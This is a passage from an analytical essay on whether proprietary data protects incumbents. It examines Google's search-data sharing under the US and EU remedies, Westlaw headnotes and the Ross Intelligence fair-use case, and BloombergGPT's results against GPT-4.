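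Another part of the experiment suggests that few users would notice if Google's data improved Bing's results. The researchers offered some people $10 to use Bing, and for half of them the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. Clicks on the top result fell by 15.3 percentage points, about twelve times the gain that Bing could expect from Google's data. People rated Bing lower, but its share of their searches fell by only about 3.4 points, with an uncertainty range that includes both no effect and a fall of 9 points. If the response is proportional, a 1.3-point gain in clicks would raise Bing's share by less than one point, even among people already trying Bing. Google's internal tests, disclosed at its antitrust trial, also suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing much revenue.

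This is why sharing the data barely changes Bing's market share in the simulation. Bing improves a little, and most Google users never find out. Even when Allcott and colleagues removed all the other frictions, sharing moved the shares by less than half a percentage point. When they assumed that users respond to quality as strongly as their experiment allowed, the effect of sharing was still small compared with that of the frictions. On this evidence, a rival with Google's data would still lack customers, so the data alone would not be the decisive barrier to entry.

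Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work speculative, for good reason. They assume that extra searches affect clicks only by changing the results and their order. Their curve comes from new queries, and they have to extend it to much more popular ones. The main version also leaves out what an engine learns about one query from similar ones, although a version that includes this gave similar numbers. Clicks are also an imperfect sign of quality, because someone who finds the answer on the results page has no reason to click.

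Microsoft supplied the logs, and several of the researchers have ties to Microsoft or Google. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff have worked at Microsoft Research, and Gentzkow has been a litigation consultant for Google and a member of a research network that Microsoft funded. Allcott and Gentzkow have filed a brief in the US appeal, and co-author Salz joined a separate one, according to the list of outside parties in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

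### How other estimates compare

The estimate from Bing is not unusually low. Allcott and colleagues estimate a gain of 6.1 points between a query's first search and its 5,000th, and report that Schaefer and Sapi (2023) found a gain of 3 to 5. Between 300 and 1,900 searches, the Bing curve shows a gain of 1.5 points, while a 2017 study by He and colleagues found about 2.

Klein and colleagues (2022) are more favourable to data sharing. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) summarises their work as demonstrating that large engines need to share user data for competing ones to improve. This is compatible with the results from Bing, because a small engine may need a larger engine's data to improve much, and the improvement may still be too small to win over many people.

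The type of record matters as well. Lei and colleagues cite research by Chiou and Tucker, who found no change in clicks when Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept individual users' data to 90 days. That is evidence against the idea that an old archive protects a search engine. They also cite Yoganarasimhan (2020), who found significant benefits from personalising results with a user's own history. A rival cannot get that benefit from an anonymous dataset, because it doesn't show which searches belong to the same person.

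Lei and colleagues ran an experiment on a Chinese mobile app whose owner had recently entered the search market. As people typed, the app suggested ways to complete their query, taking some suggestions from its own records and some from the market leader's autocomplete service. The researchers randomly divided more than 2.3 million users into two groups and removed the leader's suggestions for one group for 108 days.

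Without the leader's suggestions, people clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. A 10% change in those clicks led to a 1.85% change in clicks on the top search result, so clicks on the top result fell by less than 1%. Heavy users reacted more than light users.

The drop in clicks shrank from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last three or four. It shrank most for queries on which the company had gathered more searches of its own. Lei and colleagues tentatively infer that relying on the leader had slowed the company's own learning. A short trial would have overestimated the value of the leader's help by a factor of two.

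The result is encouraging for entrants, but this entrant was unusual. About 100 million people a month used its search suggestions, so it could replace what it had lost within weeks. An engine with 100,000 users would collect a thousandth as many records and might never catch up on rare queries. The company was also using the leader's finished suggestions. With the raw records behind them, it would have had to develop its own way of producing suggestions.

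### The US order

The US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text adverts beside search results. He ruled on remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment that December.

Google must share three kinds of thing with "qualified competitors":

- User-side data, meaning records of searches and of what people did with the results. Google keeps these in a very large log called Glue.
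- Parts of its web index.
- Search results and features, such as spelling corrections, maps and images, which a competitor can show to its own users. This arrangement is called syndication.

The user data would help a competitor improve its own engine, and syndication would let it offer good results before that engine was ready. A technical committee will set the privacy protections. The remedies last six years. During that time, Google also may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini app, as MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* explains.

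Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole monopoly ruling and asked Mehta to suspend the sharing in the meantime, but he refused on May 7, 2026. Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat On Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026) reports that he considered the risk of immediate harm low, partly because arranging any transfer of data would take a long time. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its brief on October 21. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9.

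The government's own appeal is about defaults. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones, and Mehta declined to ban such payments. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that a ban could affect Google's market share much more than data sharing would. They expect that, if Google could not be the default, Bing would outbid smaller engines for the position. In the simulation of that outcome, Bing reaches half of the market and each user loses $73 a year. The ban could therefore reduce Google's share but leave many people worse off, at least until new competition led to better products.

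### The European order

In Europe, the Digital Markets Act, a law on very large online platforms, has required Google since March 2024 to offer other search engines, on fair terms, anonymised data on queries, clicks, views and rankings. Google set up a licensing programme, but only one company joined, and it bought only a small sample. On July 16, 2026, the European Commission set out in detail what Google must do instead.

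| | Google's programme | The Commission's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Test for including a query | At least 30 signed-in users typed exactly the same text within 13 months | More than 50 signed-in users typed each name, number or word in it |
| Different queries removed by the test | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Individual searches, without names |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | As fresh as is feasible, but at least 7 days |
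| Price | €1.6–9.9 million for a quarter's full dataset | Google's cost of sharing, plus a capped return |
| Longest access | 3 years | 5 years |

The usefulness of the shared data depended on how it was anonymised. In Google's tests, anonymisation removed nearly all distinct queries, but these made up only 30% to 40% of total searches. The remaining queries were common ones, which a small search engine already sees. The Commission's rule normally excludes queries containing a private home address, but it can keep a query such as "bosch dryer belt replacement porto" even if only one person has ever typed it, because thousands of people have typed each of the words.

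Google proposed a compromise that would have replaced each rare query with the most similar common one. The Commission objected that this would remove the detail that makes a rare query informative. For example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer shows how the person wanted to travel.

Other steps also protect users. Google must remove account names, exact times and unusually long queries. It must also place each search in a group of at least 1,000 users with the same language, device type and location. If the group is too small, Google must use a wider location or drop the search. It may link no more than three successive searches by the same person. A recipient must keep the data separate from its other records, delete it after 13 months and pass independent audits.

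The price covers the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data. Google had wanted a price based on what the data was worth to buyers, but there was no obvious market price to copy, and its estimates ran as high as $20–25 billion. Very large-scale buyers may have to pay an additional margin, but small and medium-sized firms never do.

Companies whose AI chatbots search the web can now receive the data too. Google argued that these chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines. The Commission replied that part of such a chatbot works like any other search engine, since it takes a query and finds relevant web pages. A company may use the data to improve that part, but not to train the general-purpose language model that writes the answers.

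To qualify for Google's search data, a firm needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must have operated there for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The order will therefore do little for a start-up that can't attract its first users because its results are poor. The Commission admits that some real entrants will not qualify and suggests that recipients may pass on the benefit by selling them better search results.

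Google must start sharing in January 2027.

### Google's objections

Google says the European rules put its users' privacy at risk. It told reporters in April that under the Commission's first draft, its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named people, sometimes along with details such as a pregnancy. It also argues that contracts can't make identifiable data anonymous, and that nobody could reliably detect a recipient who broke the rules.

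The Commission answered that 10 to 15 Google engineers had spent at least two months on the tests, with none of the safeguards that recipients must have. It said Google had shown that it could identify some people from hand-picked queries, but not that an attacker could find a chosen person or identify large numbers of people. The Commission also made the rules stricter after the first draft.

The Commission's experts tested whether AOL's privacy failure could be repeated by trying to work out which searches came from the same person. When the queries were on related subjects, they were right as little as 10% of the time in a group of 1,000. When the subjects were unrelated, they did little better than chance. Google found that their report had understated the success rate for very similar queries in groups of 5,000, which was about 50%, not 20%. Linking two nearly identical searches reveals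 little new about someone, so the error is less serious than it may seem. The AOL log was harmful because it linked unrelated searches. Still, these were limited tests of a dataset that will cover a continent, and the Commission relies on contracts and audits to manage the remaining risk.

The Commission received more than 140 public comments, but they are a poor guide to who is right. Google had lobbied more than 60 organisations and experts to comment, and at least 30 of them did. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents.

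Google's other main objection is that sharing rewards rivals for work they have not done. In Europe, it said recipients could copy the output of its ranking system and benefit from its investment for free. In the United States, PPC Land reports, it argued that competitors would lose their reason to build their own search technology. It also argued that some could use the data to speed up their AI products.

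The European rules partly protect the incentive to innovate. Google doesn't have to reveal its algorithms, recipients may not systematically reproduce its results, and auditors must confirm that each recipient has credible plans to develop its own engine. The data is always at least a week old, and each recipient loses access after five years. But a company that must share what it learns from each new user has somewhat less reason to compete for that user, so the European Commission goes too far when it concludes that Google keeps all its incentives to innovate.

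The Chinese experiment gives some support to Google's argument, mainly where it concerns syndication. The entrant had been using the leader's finished suggestions, and it learned faster without them. A company that receives raw records, however, still has to build something before it can use them. The US order includes both syndication and raw records, so it is more likely than the European one to slow an entrant's learning.

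### What the orders may achieve, and the case of chatbots

If Allcott and colleagues are right, sharing click-and-query data will make Bing's results slightly better and leave Google's market share about where it is. The prediction is less certain for smaller engines, because Bing already has a great deal of data and, on a logarithmic curve, the engines with the least data have the most to gain. If click-through rises by half a point with each doubling of data, an engine that went from a thousandth of Google's data to all of it would gain about five points, compared with 1.3 for Bing. This is a rough extension of a curve measured on a single engine. Even if it is correct, people would have to try the smaller engine to discover that it had improved.

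Bing's main disadvantage in the experiment was that Google users had not tried it. Chatbots may not have this problem, since hundreds of millions of people already use ChatGPT. Google's rivals in chatbots have customers and capable language models, but far fewer records than Google of which web pages satisfy which queries. The Commission believes that Google's chatbots are better than ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Vibe at finding material on the web because of Google's search data. We can't tell from the experiment whether this is true, because it compared Google with Bing in 2024.

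Search quality may also affect chatbot users differently. People can skip a bad result at the top of a list, so reversing Bing's results did limited harm. A chatbot reads the pages itself and writes a single answer, so if it finds the wrong page, the user may get a wrong answer without seeing the better pages further down. A small improvement in ranking could therefore be worth more in a chatbot than on a results page, though people may also find it harder to notice.

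However, the shared data may not suit chatbots well. People often write to chatbots in full sentences, but Google must remove the longest queries. For AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, Google will share only the first query of each session. The rules don't yet cover data from Gemini. Chatbot companies will mostly learn how people use an ordinary search engine, which will help them find pages but teach them little about how conversations develop.

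Google's rivals may still want the data because it could save them money. Many of them pay a larger engine for at least some of their search results. If they knew which pages people see and click on Google, they could build a better index and buy fewer results. One company, which the Commission does not name, is building a search engine that should handle about 80% of its traffic from its own index. Such a company could become cheaper to run and less dependent on a competitor even if its users noticed no difference, and the benefit would not immediately show up in click-through rates or market shares.

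## Legal research, from Westlaw's headnotes to open case law

Nobody owns the text of a US court decision, so anyone may copy it, sell it or train a model on it. Lawyers still pay a lot to search these decisions, mostly through Thomson Reuters's Westlaw and RELX's LexisNexis. Both companies sell the decisions together with notes that their editors have added over many decades. A rival can read the same decisions and write its own notes, whereas it can't collect Google's search records again. The obstacles are the cost of writing the notes and doubt about whether lawyers would trust them.

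### What a legal database contains

Suppose a tenant slips on an icy step, and her lawyer wants to know whether the landlord had to clear it. A state court answered that question in 1994, halfway through a long opinion that deals with nine other issues. On Westlaw, the lawyer would see a headnote, a short summary of that point of law, above the opinion and could click it to reach the right passage. She could then look up other cases on the same topic. A citator, which tracks how later courts treated each decision, would show her whether a higher court had overruled this one.

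| Layer | What it does | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Give the judges' own words | Nobody |
| Headnotes | Summarise each point of law and link to the passage | The publisher |
| Topic system (Key Numbers on Westlaw) | Groups headnotes from different cases by subject | The publisher |
| Citator (KeyCite on Westlaw, Shepard's on LexisNexis) | Lists later cases that cite a decision and flags those that weaken it | The publisher, though not the bare fact that one case cites another |
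| Commentary | Explains an area of law in textbooks and guides | The publisher or author |

Westlaw has more than 28 million headnotes. Its editors try to keep each one under 800 characters and generally follow the court's language, but a headnote must also make sense to someone who hasn't read the opinion. Headnotes make good training data because each one pairs a legal point with the passage that supports it, which is the kind of match a search engine for legal questions has to learn. Thomson Reuters itself used them to train an AI search function called WestSearch Plus, according to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the appeals court's opinion in the main lawsuit over such data.

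### How Ross Intelligence got its training data

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain English instead of building keyword searches. Ross's product would reply with passages from about ten million court opinions, none of them under copyright.

Ross had the opinions but lacked the examples of questions and good answers that its software needed to learn from. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to use Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor, according to the district court's opinion, published by FindLaw.

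Ross then hired a company called LegalEase Solutions, which produced about 25,000 training memos with the help of a subcontractor:

1. A memo writer took a legal question, often by rewording a Westlaw headnote.
2. The writer added four to six passages from court opinions.
3. The writer labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
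4. Ross converted the memos into a form its software could read and trained on them.

Ross's customers never saw a headnote, but Ross advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross shut down its service in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*).

Ross used about 21,000 of Westlaw's headnotes, or 0.076% of the total, according to its petition to the appeals court (ROSS Intelligence, 2025). It could have paid lawyers to write the questions from the opinions instead of the headnotes. If that had added 20 minutes to each of the 25,000 memos, the extra work would have taken about 8,300 hours and cost roughly $500,000 at $60 an hour. These assumptions are illustrative, but they suggest that a well-funded start-up could have afforded the work, not just a century-old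 publisher.

### From the first ruling to the appeal

The outcome of the dispute depended on whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright to protect them and, if so, whether Ross's copying was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. To decide fair use, judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work.

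Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of this to a jury in 2023. In February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that he found harm to Westlaw's research business and to a potential market for training data. His ruling covered 2,243 headnotes. For each, the question in Ross's memo was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the court's own words, that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

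The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his decision on September 29, 2026. It was the first US appeals court to rule on whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use.

On originality, the court held that editors make creative choices when they decide which legal points to summarise, which facts to include and how to phrase them. Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports wide access to writers' work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. For example, there may be few accurate ways to say that a landlord must clear ice within a reasonable time.

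This disagreement matters less to entrants than it may seem, because copyright doesn't prevent them from reading the same opinion and independently writing a similar summary. The court also left open whether copyright protects a headnote that repeats the judge's words exactly.

### Substitution and the market for training data

Ross argued that it had used the headnotes for a new purpose, because Westlaw shows them to lawyers while Ross only trained software on them. The court called this use "minimally transformative, at best," because Ross's software, like Westlaw, was meant to help people find relevant law.

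Ross also relied on earlier cases in which courts had let software companies copy code. In those cases, Brinsa explains, the copying was necessary to make programs work together. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions, but it used headnotes because they were quicker. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. Nor did the court excuse Ross for having taken less than a tenth of a percent of the headnotes, because each headnote is a complete work and Ross did not need any of them.

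On the market factor, the simpler point was that Ross had built a product to replace Westlaw, and customers who switched to it stopped paying Thomson Reuters. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court also found the market for licensing headnotes to AI developers to be "rapidly developing", and that a lack of licences to other companies did not prove there was no market. The court counted Thomson Reuters' own use of headnotes for training as evidence that they had value for this purpose.

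Mills's headline goes further than the ruling. The court weighed the existence of a licensing market alongside Ross's direct competition with Westlaw and the lack of any need to copy. It did not hold that training is unfair wherever such a market exists.

The argument about licences is also partly circular. Counting the lost licence fee as harm assumes that Ross needed a licence, which it didn't if its copying was fair use. Thomson Reuters had also refused to sell Ross a licence at any price. A market for headnotes may well develop, but it won't help entrants if the owner sells only to companies that don't compete with it. Jones and Tonetti predict that a firm will behave this way when it fears that a buyer will use its data to displace it.

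### Why the ruling may not settle other cases

Ross's software returned passages from existing opinions, and the court stressed that it was not a generative AI system, which produces new text. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow decision. Its lawyers wrote, "This is not a generative AI case," and accepted that such copying might be fair in other circumstances, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*.

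The distinction may help the developer of a general chatbot, who can argue that it does many things its training texts do not. It probably helps a legal start-up less, because a program that learned from headnotes and wrote legal memos would be generative but would still compete with Westlaw for the same lawyers. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) expects the court's reasoning to reach generative systems too. Madigan was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Lawyers are likely to test this soon in other pending lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

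Several newer legal research companies had backed Ross on appeal in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). The decision leaves them free to train on the opinions, which were central to the court's reasoning. But Ross had closed five years before the court ruled. A small company sued by an incumbent may run out of money long before it learns whether it broke the law, which may discourage investors even when the company has a good case.

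### Open collections of court decisions

Ross needed a bank of ten million opinions to begin with. A start-up can now download most of an equivalent collection for free.

Harvard Law School's library scanned about 40 million pages of printed law reports for its Caselaw Access Project, which contains more than 6 million decisions going back to the seventeenth century. The start-up Ravel Law paid for the scanning, and in return Harvard restricted bulk and commercial use for several years. LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017. The restrictions ended in 2024, so a new company can now build a commercial product on the whole collection.

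CourtListener, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, collects new opinions from courts' websites and links the citations in each opinion to the cases cited. In 2024, Harvard's library and the Free Law Project released COLD Cases, a dataset of 8.3 million decisions in a format suited to training and analysis.

These collections have three important gaps.

- **Currency:** Harvard's scans end around 2020, and a downloaded copy of COLD Cases doesn't include decisions published after its release. CourtListener adds new ones, but it depends on hundreds of courts that publish in different formats and sometimes move or correct their files.
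- **Coverage:** Harvard scanned officially published reports, which leave out most decisions of lower courts. A lawyer who wants to know how a particular trial judge handles icy steps may find little.
- **Editorial content:** Harvard removed headnotes that were still under copyright. CourtListener can show that a 2011 case cites the 1994 one, but a link alone doesn't show whether the later court followed the earlier decision or overruled it.

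The first gap is the most dangerous for a lawyer and the most routine to fix. An entrant needs software that checks every court's website each day and staff who notice when it breaks. Both cost money every year, but Westlaw has to pay for the same work.

### What entrants did

Casetext, founded in 2013, built a research service on court opinions and used software to do much of what a citator does. In March 2023 it launched CoCounsel, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that could answer legal questions and review documents. Thomson Reuters bought the company that year for $650 million. Casetext is good evidence that a new company could build a valuable legal product without Westlaw's headnotes. But the sale removed an independent competitor and let Thomson Reuters combine CoCounsel with Westlaw's content.

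Clio, which sells software for running a law firm, bought the legal research company vLex in 2025 for $1 billion. vLex had earlier merged with Fastcase, a cheaper rival to Westlaw, and held legal documents from more than 100 countries. Clio evidently preferred buying a collection to assembling one from open data. It also got vLex's customers, engineers and AI assistant, Vincent, so we can't infer from the price what the collection alone was worth.

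Harvey, a start-up founded in 2022 that sells AI assistants to large law firms, made an agreement with LexisNexis in 2025. Under the agreement, Harvey's users can send a question to LexisNexis and get an answer with citations and Shepard's checks, but Harvey doesn't get a copy of the LexisNexis collection to train its own models on. The arrangement resembles the syndication of search results in the US order against Google, and it makes Harvey dependent on a company that sells a competing assistant.

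Contracts can also restrict data that copyright doesn't protect. Alexi, a Canadian start-up, had licensed case law from Fastcase. In November 2025 Fastcase, by then part of Clio, sued it for allegedly using the data to build a competing product when the contract allowed only internal research. Although nobody owns the opinions, a company that gets them from a competitor may have to promise not to compete, which it wouldn't have to do if it downloaded them from Harvard.

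Descrybe, a small US company, used language models to summarize millions of openly available opinions and let people search them for free. Summarizing opinions is roughly what Westlaw's editors do when they write headnotes, though a summary of a whole case is less precise than a note on each legal point.

### Tests of legal AI tools

If their editorial layer gives Westlaw and LexisNexis a large advantage, their AI tools should be noticeably more accurate than tools built without such a layer. Researchers have tested this only indirectly.

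In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to several systems (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's assistant hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's on 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, on 43%. Access to a database seems to help. But Westlaw's assistant hallucinated about twice as often as its main competitor's, despite Westlaw's headnotes and Key Numbers, so how a tool finds and uses its sources must also matter a great deal.

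In another 2025 study, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with vLex's Vincent, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both tools improved the students' work. The general model, o1-preview, had no legal database. It deepened their analysis more than Vincent did but led to more invented or false material. Students using Vincent made about as many such errors as those working without AI.

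Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared three newer legal research tools with ChatGPT and with practising lawyers in October 2025. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT, which could search the web, was about as accurate as the specialist tools, though they cited better sources. None of the products came from Thomson Reuters or LexisNexis, so the test shows that tools can do well without those companies' editorial content, but not whether they would do better with it.

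None of these comparisons isolates the value of the headnotes. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same model the same opinions and questions, once with headnotes and once without. Thomson Reuters could easily run that test, but an entrant would need its permission. The models in these studies are also far weaker than those available in late 2026. Better models could make headnotes less useful, because they can find the relevant passage without help, but they could also make better use of a citator.

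### Is the editorial layer still a barrier?

The case for this view is stronger for citators than for headnotes. A weak headnote wastes a lawyer's time, but a missed warning can lead her to rely on a decision that is no longer law. Some warnings are also hard to produce. A language model can easily flag a sentence like "we overrule the 1994 decision", but if the court abolishes the legal rule behind that decision without naming the decision, someone has to work out which of thousands of older cases are now unsafe to rely on.

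An incumbent can check a new system against decades of its editors' judgments. An entrant has to pay lawyers to create its own test set, and copying the incumbent's warnings for this purpose could lead to another lawsuit like the one against Ross. An automated system that misjudged only 1% of 8.3 million decisions would still give 83,000 of them the wrong status.

Yet the established citators make many mistakes. In 2018, Paul Hellyer, a law librarian, compared three citators using 357 citations that at least one of them had marked as negative. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third, while BCite, a newer service from Bloomberg Law, missed or mislabelled more than two thirds. The older services therefore had an advantage over a wealthy newcomer, but an entrant has to match a lower standard than lawyers may assume. Language models have also improved greatly since 2018,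 and they can read the full text of a later opinion instead of relying on particular phrases.

Language models have made it cheap to summarize court opinions. Suppose an average opinion has 3,000 words, or about 4,000 tokens, and a model writes 500 tokens of notes on it. For 8.3 million opinions, the model would read about 33 billion tokens and write about 4 billion. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written, that would cost about $25,000. With a model ten times as expensive, it would cost about $250,000, although checking a sample of the results could easily cost more. An entrant could afford to repeat the work whenever a better model came out.

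Westlaw's archive of old headnotes gives it little direct advantage in annotating new decisions. Its editors and an entrant's model start with the same unannotated opinion on the same day, and the model can annotate it within minutes.

Headnotes no longer look like a barrier to entry, because capable models with access to open opinions are a fairly good substitute. Citators are still a partial barrier, especially for older decisions that later courts have weakened without explicitly overruling them. The textbooks and guides are harder to replace from opinions alone, since they contain experts' advice on matters that judges never discuss, such as how to negotiate a lease.

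Trust may now protect the incumbents more than any of these layers does. A court can punish a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist or is no longer good law, and a law firm partner will find it easier to defend having checked Shepard's than a start-up's citator. An entrant may therefore have to persuade firms to pay for its product on top of Westlaw or LexisNexis, even if its answers are just as accurate.

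## Bloomberg's financial archive and general-purpose models

Bloomberg sells financial news, prices and company records, mainly through the Terminal, a subscription service for traders and analysts. Its staff have collected and sorted financial documents for forty years. If a private archive gives its owner a better AI model, Bloomberg should have been among the first to benefit. In March 2023 it published BloombergGPT, a test of this idea. The model beat the open models of its day on most financial tasks, but GPT-4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released the same month, beat BloombergGPT on most of the tasks researchers tried on both.

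### What Bloomberg trained on

BloombergGPT has 50.6 billion parameters. Its training set contains 709 billion tokens, about half of them financial (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, *BloombergGPT*, 2023).

| Source | Tokens | Share | Who else could get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from sites with financial content | 298 billion | 42.0% | Anyone who crawled the same sites |
| News, mostly from other publishers | 38 billion | 5.3% | Mostly anyone who paid for it |
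| Company filings | 14 billion | 2.0% | Anyone, mostly from a free US government database |
| Press releases | 9 billion | 1.2% | Anyone who collected them |
| Bloomberg's own articles and analysis | 5 billion | 0.7% | Nobody without Bloomberg's permission |
| General-purpose public datasets | 345 billion | 48.7% | Anyone |

Bloomberg's own writing made up 0.7% of the text, or about 1.1% including the Bloomberg TV transcripts that Wu and colleagues count as news. A rival could have obtained most of the rest, but it would have had to find the right websites, extract text from long PDFs and remove duplicates. Bloomberg already had people and software doing much of this work. For training, its archive was valuable more for the labour it saved than for text that nobody else had.

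Bloomberg also trained the model on documents, not on the databases of prices and company figures that its customers look things up in.

The archive was still too small for Bloomberg's computing budget, which required about 1.1 trillion tokens under a standard rule for balancing a model's size against its data. Wu and colleagues could have added more general text, but they did not want the financial share to fall below half.

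### BloombergGPT against open models

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three open-weight models on five public financial tests. BloombergGPT came first on four and averaged 62.5 points out of 100. The best of the others, BLOOM, averaged 54.4, although it was more than three times as large and its developers had used more than twice the computing power. BLOOM was also trained on many languages, which probably lowered its scores on these English tests.

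BloombergGPT did even better on Bloomberg's private tests. In one set, models had to judge whether a text was good or bad news for a particular company or country. "Company to cut 10,000 jobs" sounds bad, but investors may welcome it because they expect higher profits. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on these tests, and the best open model averaged 35.8. It also led by 6 points at matching company names to their stock-market symbols. But BLOOM did slightly better at simply picking out the names of people, companies and places.

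Wu and colleagues give most of the credit to the dataset. This is plausible, but they did not train a matching model without the financial text, so we can't tell how much that text contributed. One of their tests suggests that the useful data was not especially secret. They measured how well each model predicted new financial documents, and BloombergGPT's lead was largest on company filings. These are public, but other developers had probably left them out of their training data because they are usually PDFs.

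### GPT-4 on the same tasks

Soon afterwards, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran OpenAI's models on the same kinds of public test. Several of the researchers worked at the bank J.P. Morgan. The table combines their results with Bloomberg's. The last column shows scores for small models, each trained for one task. All scores are out of 100.

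| Task | Best open model | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether news is good or bad for investors | 50 | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Judge the tone of news and posts about a given company | 53 | 75 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Classify headlines about gold | 79 | 82 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Find names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Answer a series of questions about company accounts | 36 | 43 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

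GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. Its biggest lead on a reasoning task was on company accounts, where a model has to find figures in a table and calculate with them. Human experts scored 89 on this task. GPT-4 led even though BloombergGPT was given the correct answers to earlier questions in each series, while Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's models the answers those models had given earlier, including mistakes.

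BloombergGPT did well at identifying names and beat ChatGPT at classifying headlines, but neither result is strong evidence that Bloomberg's archive helped. GPT-NeoX, a free general-purpose model with 20 billion parameters, identified names just as well. The headline scores are not directly comparable, because Bloomberg tested nine categories and Li and colleagues tested only six after the dataset's creators changed it.

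The comparison has other weaknesses. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper because Bloomberg had not released the model, and the test questions were not always identical. GPT-4 was probably also much larger. OpenAI has not published its size, but Epoch AI, a research institute, has estimated that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly ninety times as many as BloombergGPT required. OpenAI had also given its models extensive post-training, while Bloomberg had not trained its model to follow instructions.

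These results show that more computing power and better post-training could outweigh whatever advantage Bloomberg's archive gave. An entrant could benefit from that computing power and post-training without matching OpenAI's spending, by paying OpenAI for each query. The results don't prove that the archive was useless for training, because a GPT-4 that had also learned from it might have done even better.

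The small specialist models make a better case for proprietary data than BloombergGPT does, because they came first on two of the five tasks, but they needed very little data. The one that found names learned from a few hand-labelled agreements, part of a public collection of only 55,000 words. When its developers trained the same kind of model on general news instead, the score fell from 83 to 17. *Is ChatGPT a Financial Expert?*, another comparison from 2023, found that ChatGPT generally trailed such specialists on nine datasets, especially private ones. A firm's own labelled examples may help with its own unusual tasks, even if its archive doesn't produce a better general model.

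### Specialised models since 2023

Developers still build financial models, but most now start from an existing general model instead of training from scratch. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025) argues that the resulting models often beat GPT-4 at specialised work such as judging sentiment, and that the open ones are cheaper to use. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) also argues for adapting general models to finance. But GPT-4 is more than three years old, so beating it is now much less impressive.

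More recent work suggests that specialisation helps most with simple tasks. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) finds large gains from specialisation in classifying text, but general models are still ahead on complex reasoning. Its own trial compared general models from 2024 with smaller specialised ones, so size is again part of the explanation.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested whether models could find mistakes in financial documents. Two general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, scored 40% and 43%. Two financial models, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B, scored substantially lower. Their developers had started from an older generation of Qwen, so a newer general model did better than an older model of about the same size with financial training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its archive may have to repeat the work with each new generation to keep its lead.

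General-purpose models vary in how well they answer finance questions. *JFinBench* (2026) uses 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese financial exams, which are recent enough that models are unlikely to have memorised them. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 12 percentage points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both are general-purpose models, and the gap could come from data, size or training methods. An entrant that builds on open weights may still start behind on a particular country's tax and accounting rules.

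### What open financial data provides

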